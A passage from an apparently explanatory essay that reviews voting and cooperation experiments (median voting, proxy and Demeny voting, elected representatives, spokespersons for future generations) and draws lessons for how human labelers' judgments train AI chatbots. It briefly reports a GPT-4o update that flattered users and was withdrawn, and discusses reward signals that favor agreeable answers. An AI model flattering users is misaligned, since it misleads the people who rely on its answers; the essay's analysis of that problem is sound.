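With a threshold of 30, an equal share is only 6 units, so each player has to give up 70 cents of a possible dollar. Most groups still took no more than the threshold. Players seem to have cared more about how much they gave up than about whether successors would exist. But the sums were small. A labeler who loses $2.50 by checking two answers gives up more than any player could, and faces the same choice again on the next task.

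### Three people bound, two people free

In partial voting, the median of three players' proposals bound those three. The other two took whatever they liked without learning the result of the vote. If both took 20 units, the group could take only 10 more without exceeding the threshold, so the three voters could save the pool only by limiting themselves to 3 units each.

Partial voting did better than free choice at first but failed over a longer run. Among first groups, 70% spared the pool under partial voting, compared with 20% under free choice. The researchers also formed random groups from the choices people had made and simulated 10,000 pools under each rule. After 15 player generations, 84% of pools survived under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Hauser and Rand called partial voting about as bad as having no vote, which is too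 harsh a description of the early rounds.

Those figures imply that a typical group spares the pool about 99% of the time under full voting and about 75% under partial voting. Someone who watched a single round of partial voting might think the rule worked fairly well.

### When nobody knows the exact threshold

Players in the original game knew exactly how much they could safely take. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told half of their groups only that the threshold lay between 30 and 50. It was always 40, and there was a 70% chance that another group would follow. A total of 415 people made a decision. Another 316 joined and read the rules but could not make one because an earlier group had emptied their pool.

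| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 16.7% (2 of 12 groups) | 23.1% (3 of 13) |
| Median voting | 87.5% (28 of 32) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

These percentages cover only groups that started with a full pool, so they cannot be compared with the 6% in the earlier experiment. Uncertainty made no clear difference, with or without a vote. Other experiments have found that uncertainty reduces cooperation, and Balmford and colleagues suggest that cooperation under free choice was already too low here to fall much further.

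In one of their examples, five players choose 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20. The sum is 52, which is over the threshold of 40, so the pool would not refill without voting. Under voting, everyone gets the median, 8, so the group takes exactly 40 and the pool refills.

Median voting can also destroy a pool that individual choices would have preserved. If five players choose 0, 0, 9, 9 and 9, they take a total of 27, which is safe. Under a median vote, each would take 9, and the total of 45 would destroy the pool. The median limits the effect of unusual generosity as well as unusual greed, and it helped in the experiment because the extreme players were mostly greedy.

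To separate the effect of taking the median from the effect of voting on people's choices, Balmford and colleagues applied the median afterward to the choices of people who had played without a vote, so any improvement came from the median alone. They simulated 1,000 pools per condition, each for 20 generations of players.

| Share of simulated groups that spared the pool | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
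|---|---|---|
| Free choices, added up | 19% | 8% |
| The same free choices, with the median applied | 33% | 56% |
| Choices made under median voting | 90% | 78% |

With a known threshold, counting explains about 14 of the 71 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. With an uncertain one, it explains about 48 of the 70, because free choices were more spread out. In the simulated groups, their mean was 12.1 but their median was 8, just low enough to save the pool. With a known threshold, the median free choice was 9, one unit too high to save it.

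This split is much less certain than it looks. The simulation drew every later group from people who had played in later groups, and so few pools survived without voting that there were only 25 such people across both conditions. Running 1,000 simulated pools cannot make up for such a small sample. The experiment supports the conclusion that counting and changed behavior both matter, but not a precise share for each.

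Balmford and colleagues also asked players what they expected the others to choose. Players' own choices followed the average they expected when there was no vote, but under voting they followed the expected median, as conditional cooperators' choices should. Their estimates imply that a player who expected everyone else to choose 8 chose about two units less under voting than without it. Reassurance about the others therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation, though players earned nothing for accurate guesses and may not have thought hard about them.

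### The voters have to be willing

A selfish player in this game does best by voting for 20, because all the gains from taking less go to later groups. Five selfish voters would therefore exhaust the pool at once, just as they would without a vote. In an ordinary public goods game, members of a group benefit from one another's contributions, so even selfish people vote for a high contribution when the vote binds everyone to the same amount.

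Median voting therefore works only if a majority already want to spare their successors, and it amplifies whatever the majority prefers. In the formula above, the pool survives 81% of the time when 68% of voters are willing to spare it, but only 16% of the time when 30% are. The majority can also be slim, as in the 2023 experiment, where just 52% of people who chose freely under a known threshold took 8 units or fewer. It is unknown whether most people would be as generous with more money at stake, and median voting could fail suddenly if the willing majority shrank.

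The basic result is well supported. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 studies and confirmed 13. Median voting was one of the clearest successes. The effect in 22 new groups had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.82 in the original study. They tested only the first generation of players, so they confirmed the immediate effect but not the long survival of the pools.

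Hauser and colleagues also offered much weaker evidence from outside the laboratory. Across 128 countries, more democratic ones scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy, and democracy scores alone accounted for 36% of the variation. But national wealth, corruption and other conditions could affect both scores, and adjusting for several of these shrank the estimated effect of democracy by more than 60%. The energy index also counts reliable and affordable supply, which benefits people alive now. On the environmental part of the index alone, the link remained after the adjustments. As Hauser and colleagues acknowledge, the finding is preliminary and does not show that democracy caused the better scores. Democracies also do not set energy policy by taking the median of their citizens' proposals.

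### How closely AI feedback resembles the game

In the game, successors get the whole pool if the group takes 40 units and nothing if it takes 41. Most effects of AI feedback are probably more gradual, because one careless comparison among many thousands barely changes a reward model. This makes the choice between median voting and individual decisions less important. If each unit taken left successors with one unit less, the vote in the example of 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20 would save them 12 units instead of the whole pool. AI development also has some all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they are rarely as final. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas no later group in the game could refill an empty pool.

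Players knew far more about the consequences of their choices than most labelers do. Even players who weren't told the exact threshold knew that it lay between 30 and 50, that taking less was always safer and that taking too much would leave nothing. A labeler often doesn't know which company will use a judgment, let alone whom it will affect. Two labelers who both care about later users may also disagree about which answer would help them, whereas everyone in the game could see that taking 8 was better for successors than taking 20.

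Some of this ignorance is avoidable. *When money is not enough* (Testori, 2026) reports two experiments with a similar shared pool and more than 2,200 participants. People managed the pool more sustainably when they knew that their decisions affected a future generation. Moderate payments alone did not achieve this, but payments and awareness together worked best. A company could, at almost no cost, tell labelers who is likely to rely on a model, although it would have to be less secretive about its projects. The experiments did not test whether labelers would respond as the players did.

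A median also requires values that can be ordered. Players in the game propose a number from 0 to 20, but many labelers only choose between two answers. With two options, the median is the majority's choice, and Katsuki and Hizen (2020) found voting much less helpful when groups in a related game chose between two fixed alternatives. With three or more answers, there may be no median. If one labeler ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard training on comparisons avoids this cycle by scoring each answer on its average chance of winning, which is not a median.

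Developers could also take the median of labelers' proposals for how many points a rubric should give for reassurance, or how much weight user ratings should have in training, on a scale with a fixed top and bottom. These decisions affect many answers at once, so one person's extreme preference could do more harm there than in a single comparison.

The sacrifice also differs, because generous players in the games give up money, while careful labelers give up time. The vote can make everyone else give up the same amount of money, but no method of combining finished labels can make the other labelers spend ten minutes checking the facts. Once a labeler has done the checking, though, picking the answer that is better for later users usually takes no further sacrifice. The temptation to pick the worse answer may then be weaker than the temptation the players faced, unless reviewers or the written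 instructions favor that answer.

### What a median of labelers' judgments would protect

A median would protect later users from a minority of providers who exaggerate, such as the labeler in the earlier example who overstated the value of caution. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions about how preferences vary, the benefit lost by using a median instead of an average shrinks as the number of labelers grows.

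Those assumptions matter because a median does not reflect how much is at stake for each person. Everyone in a group had the same amount to gain in the game, but in the earlier example of the college advice chatbot, a minority of customers had far more at stake than the rest. A median would leave out the grant information that minority needed, even though everybody answered honestly.

A majority vote also would not correct a mistake that most labelers share. The formula for the pool also describes five labelers who each judge an answer independently. If each has a 70% chance of spotting a misleading answer, a majority will spot it 84% of the time. But if the answer is so agreeable that each has only a 30% chance, a majority will spot it 16% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Adding more labelers would then make the majority wrong even more often. Labelers probably make this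 kind of mistake with flattery, because so many people like it at first.

Even the median's protection against exaggeration depends on what labelers want. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies labelers who repeatedly report how likely one answer is to be better than another, and who want their own reports to count. Under a median only the middle report counts, so each labeler tries to guess where the middle will be. They can all settle on the same number even if none of them believes it. Players in the pool game had no reason to do this, because their pay depended on the amount chosen, not on who proposed it. Labelers who could lose their accounts for disagreeing with colleagues are more like those Hao and Duan describe.

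Hao and Duan propose instead to compare each report with what customers later turn out to prefer, and to reduce a labeler's weight in proportion to the square of the error. A labeler who thinks A has a 70% chance of being preferred expects a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from reporting 70%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so reporting honestly preserves more weight on average. This gives some later users an indirect say in whose judgment counts. But if those customers enjoy flattery, the labelers who predict that correctly will gain influence. Hao and Duan tested the method only in simulations with randomly generated preferences.

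### Who is outside the vote

In AI training, the most important player outside the vote is the developer, which decides how to use the labelers' judgments and can add other signals to them. If a panel voted for candid answers and the developer then rewarded the model for keeping users in conversation, the panel would be in the position of the three bound voters. By OpenAI's account, the signal from user ratings played a roughly similar role in the GPT-4o update.

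Other outsiders may be harder to notice, such as an expert who writes a rubric or an AI judge that retains the preferences of earlier labelers. Either can affect far more training data than any member of a panel. To make a vote binding, a company would have to apply it to these sources as well and limit how far later stages of training could override it. Voters would also need a way to check that the company had done so. Players in the full-voting game could trust the experimenters to apply the median, but labelers usually don't learn how their judgments were used.

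Rival developers are also outside the vote. One reader who replied to Hauser and Rand's blog post argued that the failure of partial voting is discouraging, because binding everyone in the real world would require a world government, which won't exist soon. The problem is less serious for AI feedback. A company that ignores later users can spread its model's habits through text that others train on, but it can't ruin every other model the way two greedy players can ruin a pool. Its competitors can filter the text, and people can use a more careful company's model if they can tell the difference.

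## Voting rules that do little for successors

Median voting saved the pool because most players were already willing to leave something for the next group. When most players are unwilling, voting helps successors much less. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, tested this with a game in which a group chooses between a larger payoff for itself and a smaller one that spares its successors a loss. They compared ordinary voting with two rules that used proxy votes, extra votes that present voters are asked to cast for people who cannot vote.

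### Six groups and a loss of 900 yen

The players were 144 Japanese students in groups of three, arranged in chains of six generations. The first group could take 3,600 yen (the selfish option) or 2,700 yen (the sustainable option). Members split the money equally, so the sustainable option cost each of them 300 yen, or roughly $3. Each time a group chose selfishly, both payoffs fell by 900 yen for every later group. If the first group chose selfishly, the second group chose between 2,700 and 1,800 yen. The first five groups would earn a total of 9,000 yen if they all chose selfishly and 13,500 yen if they all chose sustainably.

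Under ordinary voting, each member had one vote. Under two-ballot voting, each had a second vote, which the instructions described as a proxy vote for subsequent groups. Under proxy voting, only one of the three members received the extra vote. The option with more votes won, and ties were broken at random. Members could use a proxy vote however they liked.

| Rule | Votes per group | Group decisions won by the sustainable option | Chains in which no group chose it |
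|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 3 | 9.25% | 56% |
| Two-ballot voting | 6 | 17.11% | 45% |
| Proxy voting | 4 | 14.66% | 46% |

Both new rules helped a little. But even under two-ballot voting, fewer than one chain in 2,000 was sustainable from beginning to end.

These percentages come from a simulation based on real votes. Each student voted separately for every possible history of earlier choices, so members of the second player generation voted on two cases and members of the sixth on 32. A group's result depended partly on who happened to be in it. For instance, if four people vote selfishly and two sustainably, the sustainable voters have a majority in a group of three only if both are in it.

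To average over such accidents, a computer drew three of the 12 students in the first player generation and counted their votes. It then drew three of the 12 in the second and counted how they had voted given the first group's decision. It continued through the sixth player generation and repeated the procedure 50 million times for each rule.

Resampling removes the effect of chance in how students were grouped, but not in which students were recruited. The figures for each rule come from only 72 students, so a few unusually generous people could affect millions of simulated chains. Katsuki and Hizen report that the differences between the rules are statistically significant, but their test treated the simulated chains as data, and with 50 million of them almost any difference would be significant. The students who tried proxy voting were also different from those who tried the other two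 rules, so it is unclear whether two-ballot voting is better.

The low success rate under ordinary voting is more certain. In *Deliberative forms of democracy and intergenerational sustainability dilemma*, Koirala, Timilsina and Kotani (2021) ran the same game with 312 students at the same university and counted the decisions of real groups. Under a plain majority vote, 2 of 35 groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 4 of 33 after a ten-minute discussion and 10 of 36 when groups also had to write down their reasons and advice for the groups that followed.

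### What people did with the extra vote

In Katsuki and Hizen's experiment, an average of about 22% of the votes under the ordinary rule went to the sustainable option across the six generations of players. People with two votes cast their own vote in much the same way. They cast a little under half of their proxy votes for the sustainable option, so the request influenced some people, but the rest used the extra vote to support the option that paid them more.

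The counting rules also limited what a loyal proxy could achieve. Under proxy voting, the single vote for successors loses 3–1 if all three members vote selfishly on their own behalf. Under two-ballot voting, three loyal proxy votes tie with three selfish ones. If every proxy vote goes to the sustainable option and each member's own vote independently has a 22% chance of doing so, that option wins about 76% of the time under two-ballot voting and 32% under proxy voting. Two-ballot voting could therefore have worked if fewer people had ignored the request, but proxy voting would usually have failed even if everyone had followed it.

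From the fourth player generation onward, people were more likely to cast a proxy vote for the sustainable option if more of the earlier groups had chosen it. Katsuki and Hizen suggest that they may have been passing on a favor, following a custom, or had enough to be generous because their predecessors had left them more. Since most groups chose selfishly, this tendency usually worked against successors.

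### Why the two games gave opposite results

Katsuki and Hizen think their game made generosity harder than the pool game did. Players in the pool game could choose moderate amounts, but the students had only two options, so someone who wanted slightly more than 900 yen had to vote for 1,200.

The harm was also gradual. A selfish choice cost each later group 900 yen, the same amount the present group gained, whereas in the pool game it left later groups with nothing. Someone who valued a successor's yen at half their own would vote selfishly unless they had more than two later groups in mind, and students were not told how long the chain was. In the main version of the pool game, by contrast, a group that gave up 50 units preserved a pool of 100.

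Finally, the majority wanted different things in the two games. When people chose freely in the pool game, 68% took no more than an equal share of the safe amount. If only 22% had been willing to do so, as in the dilemma game, the earlier formula for five voters implies that median voting would have saved the pool just 7% of the time. The rule for counting votes therefore explains little of the contrast between the games. Plausible reasons why so few students wanted the sustainable option include the limited choice, the gradual harm, the larger sum at stake, and the difference between Japanese students and American online workers.

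An experiment could separate these causes by recruiting everyone from the same population and varying three features of one game. Players could take either any amount or one of two fixed amounts. Taking too much would either destroy the pool or shrink it gradually. Players would either vote or decide individually. All eight versions would have to require the same sacrifice to protect successors.

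The versions without a vote would show what most people want. If people showed restraint less often whenever the middle amounts were removed, even when the pool could collapse, the limited choice would be the cause. If this happened whenever the harm was gradual, the cause would be that the pool could not collapse. Experimenters could also measure people's generosity beforehand, then form some groups with a generous majority and some without. If groups with a generous majority still chose selfishly in a binding vote, the voting procedure would be the cause.

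Existing work has not resolved most of this. Even when Balmford and colleagues hid the exact threshold from players, crossing it destroyed the whole pool.

### Demeny voting

The idea of a proxy vote comes from a debate about children. In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed letting parents vote on behalf of their children, to counter the growing influence of older voters. Politicians in Germany and Hungary have discussed versions of this idea, now known as Demeny voting. It has hardly been tried, although fathers of four or more children had a second vote in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco between the world wars.

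Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015), in *Hearing the voice of future generations*, ran the first laboratory test. They put 111 students into groups of three, with two members playing the present generation and one the future generation. The two present members could take 700 yen each and leave 300 for the future member, give everyone 500, or take 300 each and leave 700. Some groups played for twice these amounts. Each group first voted under the ordinary rule. One of the two voters then received a second vote and was asked to use it for the future member, but was also reminded that they could use it as they liked.

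The extra vote did not clearly change the share of votes for the selfish option. Of the 30 people who had voted selfishly under the ordinary rule and then received a second vote, 16 used both votes for themselves. The other 14 gave at least one vote to a more generous option, which is some evidence that a simple request can persuade people to be generous when they otherwise would not have been.

Surprisingly, some people with only one vote became less generous when the other voter received an extra vote. Of the 18 who had chosen a generous option under the ordinary rule, 10 switched to the selfish one, while none of the 19 who had voted selfishly switched to a generous one. Their votes matter because a proxy holder who casts one vote for themselves and one for the future member, as requested, often leaves the decision to the other voter. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people with one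 vote may have been trying to offset the proxy vote they expected, or that having less say may have weakened their motivation to be generous. Since the ordinary vote always came first, some people may also just have become less generous the second time.

A larger experiment casts doubt on this finding. Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2019), in *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation*, asked 321 students how they would vote in each role and varied the order of the questions. The students chose between 500 yen for everyone and 600 yen for each voter with 300 yen for the future member. Some read that the extra vote was meant for the future member, while others read only that one voter had two votes.

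When the extra vote came without an explanation, the share of one-vote holders who chose the equal split fell from 35% to 30%, a drop just short of statistical significance. When the instructions explained the extra vote, the share barely changed, from 37% to 38%. This conflicts with the 2015 result, since the 2015 instructions had also explained the extra vote. The later result deserves more weight because it came from a larger study that did not always put the ordinary vote first.

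Proxy holders also behaved better in the 2019 experiment, giving 73% of their proxy votes to the equal split. If voters were paired at random, these figures imply that the equal split would win about 47% of the time with a proxy vote and 37% without one. That gain is worthwhile, but each voter in this game gave up only 100 yen for the future member to gain 200. In the 2015 game, choosing the equal split over the selfish option cost each voter 200 yen and gained the future member 200.

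Parents were not especially reliable proxies. *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023) recruited 54 visitors to a university festival and gave the extra proxy votes first to parents of children under voting age. Five of the 18 proxy votes went to the selfish option, all from people who had also chosen it for themselves. The selfish option's share of all votes fell from 53% to 48%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a group this size. Among people of the same age, parents voted less generously than non-parents.

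*Proxy Voting for Future Generations* also describes an online experiment in which 2,000 parents proposed donations to charities that work for a better future society, and everyone gave the median amount. When parents of younger children could make a second proposal on their children's behalf, the resulting donation was smaller than when every parent made only one. According to Katsuki and Hizen, mothers of younger children proposed larger donations than other people under the ordinary rule, but this difference disappeared when they had a second vote. These mothers may have been considering their children when they had only one vote, and left that to the proxy vote when they had two. However, Katsuki and Hizen's own students did not become more selfish with their first vote, so the effect may not be general.

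Proxy votes may also be a poor substitute for letting excluded people vote themselves. Hizen, Kamijo and Tamura (2023) compared the two in *Votes for excluded minorities and the voting behavior of the existing majority*. Giving excluded people their own votes increased the share of votes in their favor, but by less than expected, because some existing voters changed their choices to protect their payoffs. Giving existing voters proxy votes did not increase that share.

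### Representatives answer to the people who elect them

Another approach is to elect someone to decide. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, using a game about preventing dangerous climate change. Players had €40 each and ten rounds to pay into a shared account. If the group contributed half of its money, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it.

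In some sessions, six people played for themselves. In others, 18 people formed six "countries" of three, and one member of each country decided for all three. In the first game, 60% of the six-person groups reached the target, compared with 33% of the groups with representatives. The computer had picked these representatives at random, so voters had not yet been able to choose selfish ones. People seem to have become more competitive when they acted for others who were watching them.

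Elections then favored selfish representatives. The representatives whom voters kept after the first game had contributed less than those they voted out. A country gains from a selfish representative if the others make up the shortfall. Suppose the fair contribution is €60 per country, but one representative pays €30 and the other five pay €66 each. The group still reaches its €360 target, and each member of that representative's country keeps €30 while everyone else keeps €18. By the last of three games, the fair representatives fully covered such shortfalls in 10 of the 15 groups, up from 4 in the first game.

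Everyone who stood to lose in Milinski and colleagues' game was present, and the fair representatives could rescue the group by paying more. Later users of an AI system are not there to make up for a shortfall in today's feedback. The election result is more relevant to them because it suggests that a panel elected by a chatbot's current users would have reason to please those users, even if doing so harmed other people. This is an inference, since no later group inherited the results of the game.

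### When voting has a price

Even well-intentioned voters may stop taking part if voting costs them something. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) studied 76 online groups of five people. In each of 25 rounds, each player received 10 units and chose how much to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters doubled. In 58 groups, members could then vote to give the money to those who had contributed at least the average, give it to those who had contributed no more than the average, or share it equally. They could also abstain. The other 18 groups always shared the money equally. The players divided all the benefits among themselves and left nothing to successors, so this was not an intergenerational game.

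| Cost of a vote | Abstentions | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.4% | 6.99 units |
| 1 unit | 26.7% | 6.44 units |
| 3 units | 40.0% | 5.12 units |
| No vote, equal shares | – | 3.88 units |

Letting people vote increased contributions even when voting was expensive, but the increase was smaller when voting cost more. More and more people left the voting to others, while those who still voted did not become more inclined to reward low contributors. In rounds where a group had both voters and abstainers, abstainers received on average 3.48 units less than voters when voting was free, but 1.84 units more, after subtracting the cost of voting, when a vote cost 3 units. People who saw abstainers earn more were more likely to abstain in the next round.

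Participants also made their own behavior sound better than it was. When voting was expensive, they reported abstaining less often and voting to reward contributors more often than the experimenters had recorded.

These voters stood to gain, since a good rule encouraged others to contribute to a shared fund. Someone voting for successors gets nothing back, so costs would probably discourage them at least as much, though Salahshour and colleagues did not test this.

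### Asking labelers to rate for future users

A company that wants labelers to consider later users could add an instruction such as "Now choose the answer that would be better for people who use this model in the future," which is effectively a proxy vote. A labeler can ignore the instruction by repeating their first choice, and the company would find it hard to tell this from an honest opinion that the same answer is better for everyone.

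Following the request properly would take a labeler time, as fact-checking does. This time resembles the price of a vote in Salahshour and colleagues' experiment, except that labelers can avoid spending it without visibly abstaining.

Even a willing labeler may misjudge what later users need, and the effect would also depend on how the company combined each labeler's two ratings. Suppose 20 of 100 labelers prefer a candid answer to a flattering one when they rate for themselves, and 50 do when they rate for future users. If the company adds the two sets of votes, the candid answer gets 70 of 200 and still loses.

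Giving the second rating more weight would not reverse this result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80–20 split corresponds to a score gap of ln(80/20), or about 1.39, in favor of flattery. A 50–50 split corresponds to a gap of zero. If the company trains a reward model on each set and gives the second one a weight of w, the combined gap is

$$(1-w)\times 1.39 + w \times 0$$

This still favors flattery unless the company ignores the first rating completely, in which case the two answers tie. In the 2019 experiment, 73% of proxy votes went to the equal split. If the same share of second ratings favored the candid answer, it would lead by about 0.99 in those ratings and would win overall if w were above about 0.58. A request to consider future users can therefore reverse a result only if most labelers both follow it and judge correctly, and the company gives their second ratings enough weight.

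The wording of the company's request could help. Katsuki and Hizen's instructions referred to "subsequent groups" and did not mention sustainability. Katsuki and Hizen suggest testing whether explicitly naming future generations would make people more generous, and Testori's experiments on awareness of future generations give some reason to expect that it would. If only some labelers rated for future users, the 2019 experiment suggests that it would help to tell the others why those colleagues had extra influence.

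Asking labelers afterwards whether they had considered future users would be a poor check, because participants in Salahshour and colleagues' study described their own voting so generously. The company could learn more by taking the pairs where a labeler's two ratings differed and checking which answer served people better in the end. If the ratings almost never differed, even on answers that pleased people at first and later let them down, the extra instruction probably had no effect.

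## Experiments on motives, spokespersons and binding commitments

Asking labelers to consider future users will help only if it addresses the reason labelers neglect them. Some people don't care about their successors, while others care but see no point in making a sacrifice that the people around them will undo. The voting experiments could not distinguish between these explanations because the players were always in groups.

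### Deciding alone or in threes

Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, compared lone players with groups in a version of the intergenerational goods game. Visitors to science events in Montpellier played for a pool of 60 units, which refilled if a player generation took 30 or fewer. Some visitors made up a player generation alone, while others played in groups of three, in which each member could take up to 20 units and could not communicate with the others. Each unit was worth three times as much to group members, so every player could earn at most €9 and gave up €4.50 by taking only a fair share.

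Of the 137 lone players, 97.8% spared the pool when choosing for the first generation of players. Of the 123 players in groups of three, 69.9% took no more than their share of 10 units, close to the 68% in the original five-player game. At that rate, three strangers would all hold back only about 34% of the time. Simulated pools based on the players' actual choices lasted somewhat longer than average cooperation rates implied, because some people took far less than their share and offset those who took more.

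Nearly everyone in this sample was therefore willing to give up money for strangers when nobody else could spoil the result. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that the visitors probably cared more about the environment than the general public does. But the visitors who played alone were chosen at random, so that concern can't explain the gap between the two versions.

They explain the gap with a model that combines concern for the future with beliefs about contemporaries. A player in a group of three holds back if

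$$\beta p \ge \frac{20-z}{50-z}$$

Here β is the weight the player gives to preserving the pool for successors, p is the probability the player assigns to the others holding back enough, and z is the most the player can take without emptying the pool if they do. If the player expects the others to take 10 each, z is 10 and the right side is 0.25. Someone with a β of 0.4 will then hold back if they think the others are at least 63% likely to do so. If the others are expected to take more, leaving room for only 5 units, the right side rises to 0.33 and the same person has to be 83% sure. A lone player doesn't depend on others holding back, so only β matters.

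The experiment did not measure what players believed about one another, so the model is plausible but untested. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that some players used the group as an excuse, taking a little extra and telling themselves that the others would make up for it. The difference matters in practice because news that most colleagues are careful should encourage a pessimist, but could make the excuse more convincing to someone looking for one.

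Pessimism about others should matter less in most labeling than it did in the game. One player's restraint was worthless if the others emptied the pool, but one careful comparison slightly improves a reward model whatever other labelers do. Pessimism matters more if a company gives the same comparison to three people and keeps only the majority's choice, because a careful labeler then affects the result only when the other two disagree. They disagree half the time if each has a 50% chance of picking the better answer, but only 18% of the time if the worse answer is so flattering that each has a 10% chance. A labeler who expects the second case may reasonably skip the careful check.

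A company could avoid that problem by training on every individual choice, or by making one person responsible for a whole rubric. The lone players' behavior suggests that sole responsibility might encourage care. But those players knew exactly which choice would help their successors, whereas an expert may misjudge what later users need and, working alone, has no colleague to correct the mistake.

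### A chance of being one's own successor

Some people who rate a chatbot will also use its later versions. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, tested whether this kind of stake makes people more restrained. They put 430 students in Singapore into groups of five, each with a pool of 100 points. If a group took more than 50, the pool refilled to only 70. Half the groups learned that they had a 50% chance of inheriting their own pool in the next part of the game.

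With this stake, 46% of players took no more than an equal share of the safe amount, compared with 36% without it. The difference was far too small to save the pools, and 85 of the 86 groups took too much.

The stake was also too small to make restraint profitable in the next part alone. Suppose one player's restraint decides whether the pool refills to 100 or 70. A fifth of the extra 30 points is 6, so a 50% chance of getting it is worth 3, but taking 10 points instead of 20 means giving up 10. Players may have been thinking further ahead, or the prospect of returning may have made the future easier to picture.

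Labelers who use the product likewise gain too little from a single fact check to do it out of self-interest. But using the product might make them more careful by showing them how a bad answer affects someone who relies on it. Chang and colleagues' result gives some reason to try recruiting labelers who use the product, but not to expect much benefit.

The effect of a stake may be fragile. When the researchers played cafeteria chatter to some groups, the stake made players in those groups take more instead of less. The researchers suggest that the noise made people think of a crowd, which lowered their confidence that anyone would preserve the pool. This is a guess made after the fact, and each combination of stake and sound had only 14 or 15 groups. If the guess is right, reminding labelers that hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot could discourage them.

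The same students then played a five-round version in which they could watch the group's total grow. Only about 8% took 10 points or fewer in total. Labelers also make the same kind of choice repeatedly, though most can't see how careless their colleagues are.

### Successors from one's own group

Most labelers rate answers for people they will never meet, often in another country. In *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025) studied how much this kind of distance matters. In their first study, 1,393 online participants said whether they preferred pictures by Klee or Kandinsky, and the researchers grouped them by their answers. Each person then played the first round of the dilemma game alone. The researchers paid one in ten players, and choosing the sustainable option cost those players 45 pence.

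The second study asked 1,781 Japanese participants to imagine playing the same game with successors who were Japanese, Chinese or of unstated nationality.

| Successors | Chose the sustainable option, painter groups | Chose the sustainable option, national groups |
|---|---|---|
| From the player's own group | 58% | 54% |
| Group not stated | 49% | 42% |
| From the other group | 41% | 27% |

Even a trivial difference in taste had an effect, and a difference in nationality had a larger one. However, the choices in the national study cost nobody any money, and the gap may not be typical of other pairs of countries because Japan and China have a particular history.

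People felt more responsible for successors from their own group, and this feeling statistically accounted for much of the extra generosity in both studies. But the researchers asked about responsibility after the choice, so some participants may have been justifying what they had just done.

These players also decided alone, and fewer than half chose the sustainable option when they did not know their successors' group. Deciding alone therefore does not guarantee restraint, which limits what can be concluded from the lone players in Montpellier. Those players may have been more generous because of who they were, or because a selfish choice would have destroyed the whole pool instead of reducing a payoff.

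Most labelers learn little about who will use the model, which resembles the condition with an unstated group. Telling them more could make them more or less careful. A nurse who learns that other nurses will rely on the answers may feel responsible for them. A worker in Kenya who learns that the users are American office workers may feel less responsible. A company could describe users by a need the labeler shares, such as understanding a relative's diagnosis. Imada and colleagues suggest that naming a group that includes everyone might avoid the problem, but they did not test this.

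### Knowing about successors and being paid to spare them

Testori's experiment, mentioned earlier, found that awareness of successors made people act more sustainably. It also shows how payment can change behavior without protecting anyone. Four people shared a pool of 100 units for ten rounds. In each round, a player could take 11%, 5% or none of the pool, which then grew by 30%. If all four always took 11%, fewer than 5 units would remain at the end.

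Some groups learned that another group would inherit the pool if at least 20 units were left. Some received a one-third bonus on their earnings from the moderate option, which was to take 5%. Others had both or neither. The table gives the difference in percentage points from groups that had neither, in the first and second studies.

| | Choices of the moderate option | Groups that left at least 20 units |
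|---|---|---|
| Successors only | +10.9, +10.3 | +21.6, +21.2 |
| Bonus only | +13.0, +11.5 | +1.6, +13.7 |
| Both | +18.1, +15.9 | +25.0, +27.3 |

The bonus led people to choose the moderate option about as often as awareness of successors did, but the bonus alone did not significantly increase the share of groups that left enough for successors. Players who knew about successors more often chose to take nothing than players who received only the bonus, although nobody paid them to do so. Adding the bonus to awareness led to more moderate choices but did not clearly improve what successors received.

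A bonus for labelers could have a similar weakness. It would encourage whatever the spot checks measure, while concern for later users might also affect judgments that no test covers. In this experiment, however, players who knew about successors could also see after every round whether the pool was above the 20-unit target, and the other players had no such target. Some of the improvement may have come from having a clear goal, which a labeler comparing two answers doesn't have.

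### A spokesperson in the room

Information about successors is easy to ignore, so some researchers have asked a group member to speak for them. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three play the dilemma game with ten minutes of discussion, and in some groups they asked one member to represent future generations. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that 60% of groups with a spokesperson chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the others.

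This is a much larger improvement than any proxy vote achieved in a game of this kind, but it doesn't prove that spokespersons are persuasive. Suppose that groups of three decide by majority and each member independently favors the sustainable option with a probability of 35%. About 28% of groups would then choose it. If one member always favors it and the other two stay at 35%, the figure rises to 58%. The spokesperson's own support could therefore explain nearly all of the increase. Real discussions are not independent votes, and Kuo and colleagues say that the effect did extend to other members. Still, the effect could be smaller in larger groups. With 15 members, one certain supporter would raise the sustainable option's chances only from 11% to 18%, unless that person changed other people's minds.

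The result has not held everywhere. Kuo and colleagues write that in Bangladesh spokespersons had a significant effect in rural areas but little in cities. Another review of the same field research says they were not effective there. Asking people to take the role of future generations also did not increase their willingness to donate to environmental organizations, whether the organizations worked on immediate or distant problems.

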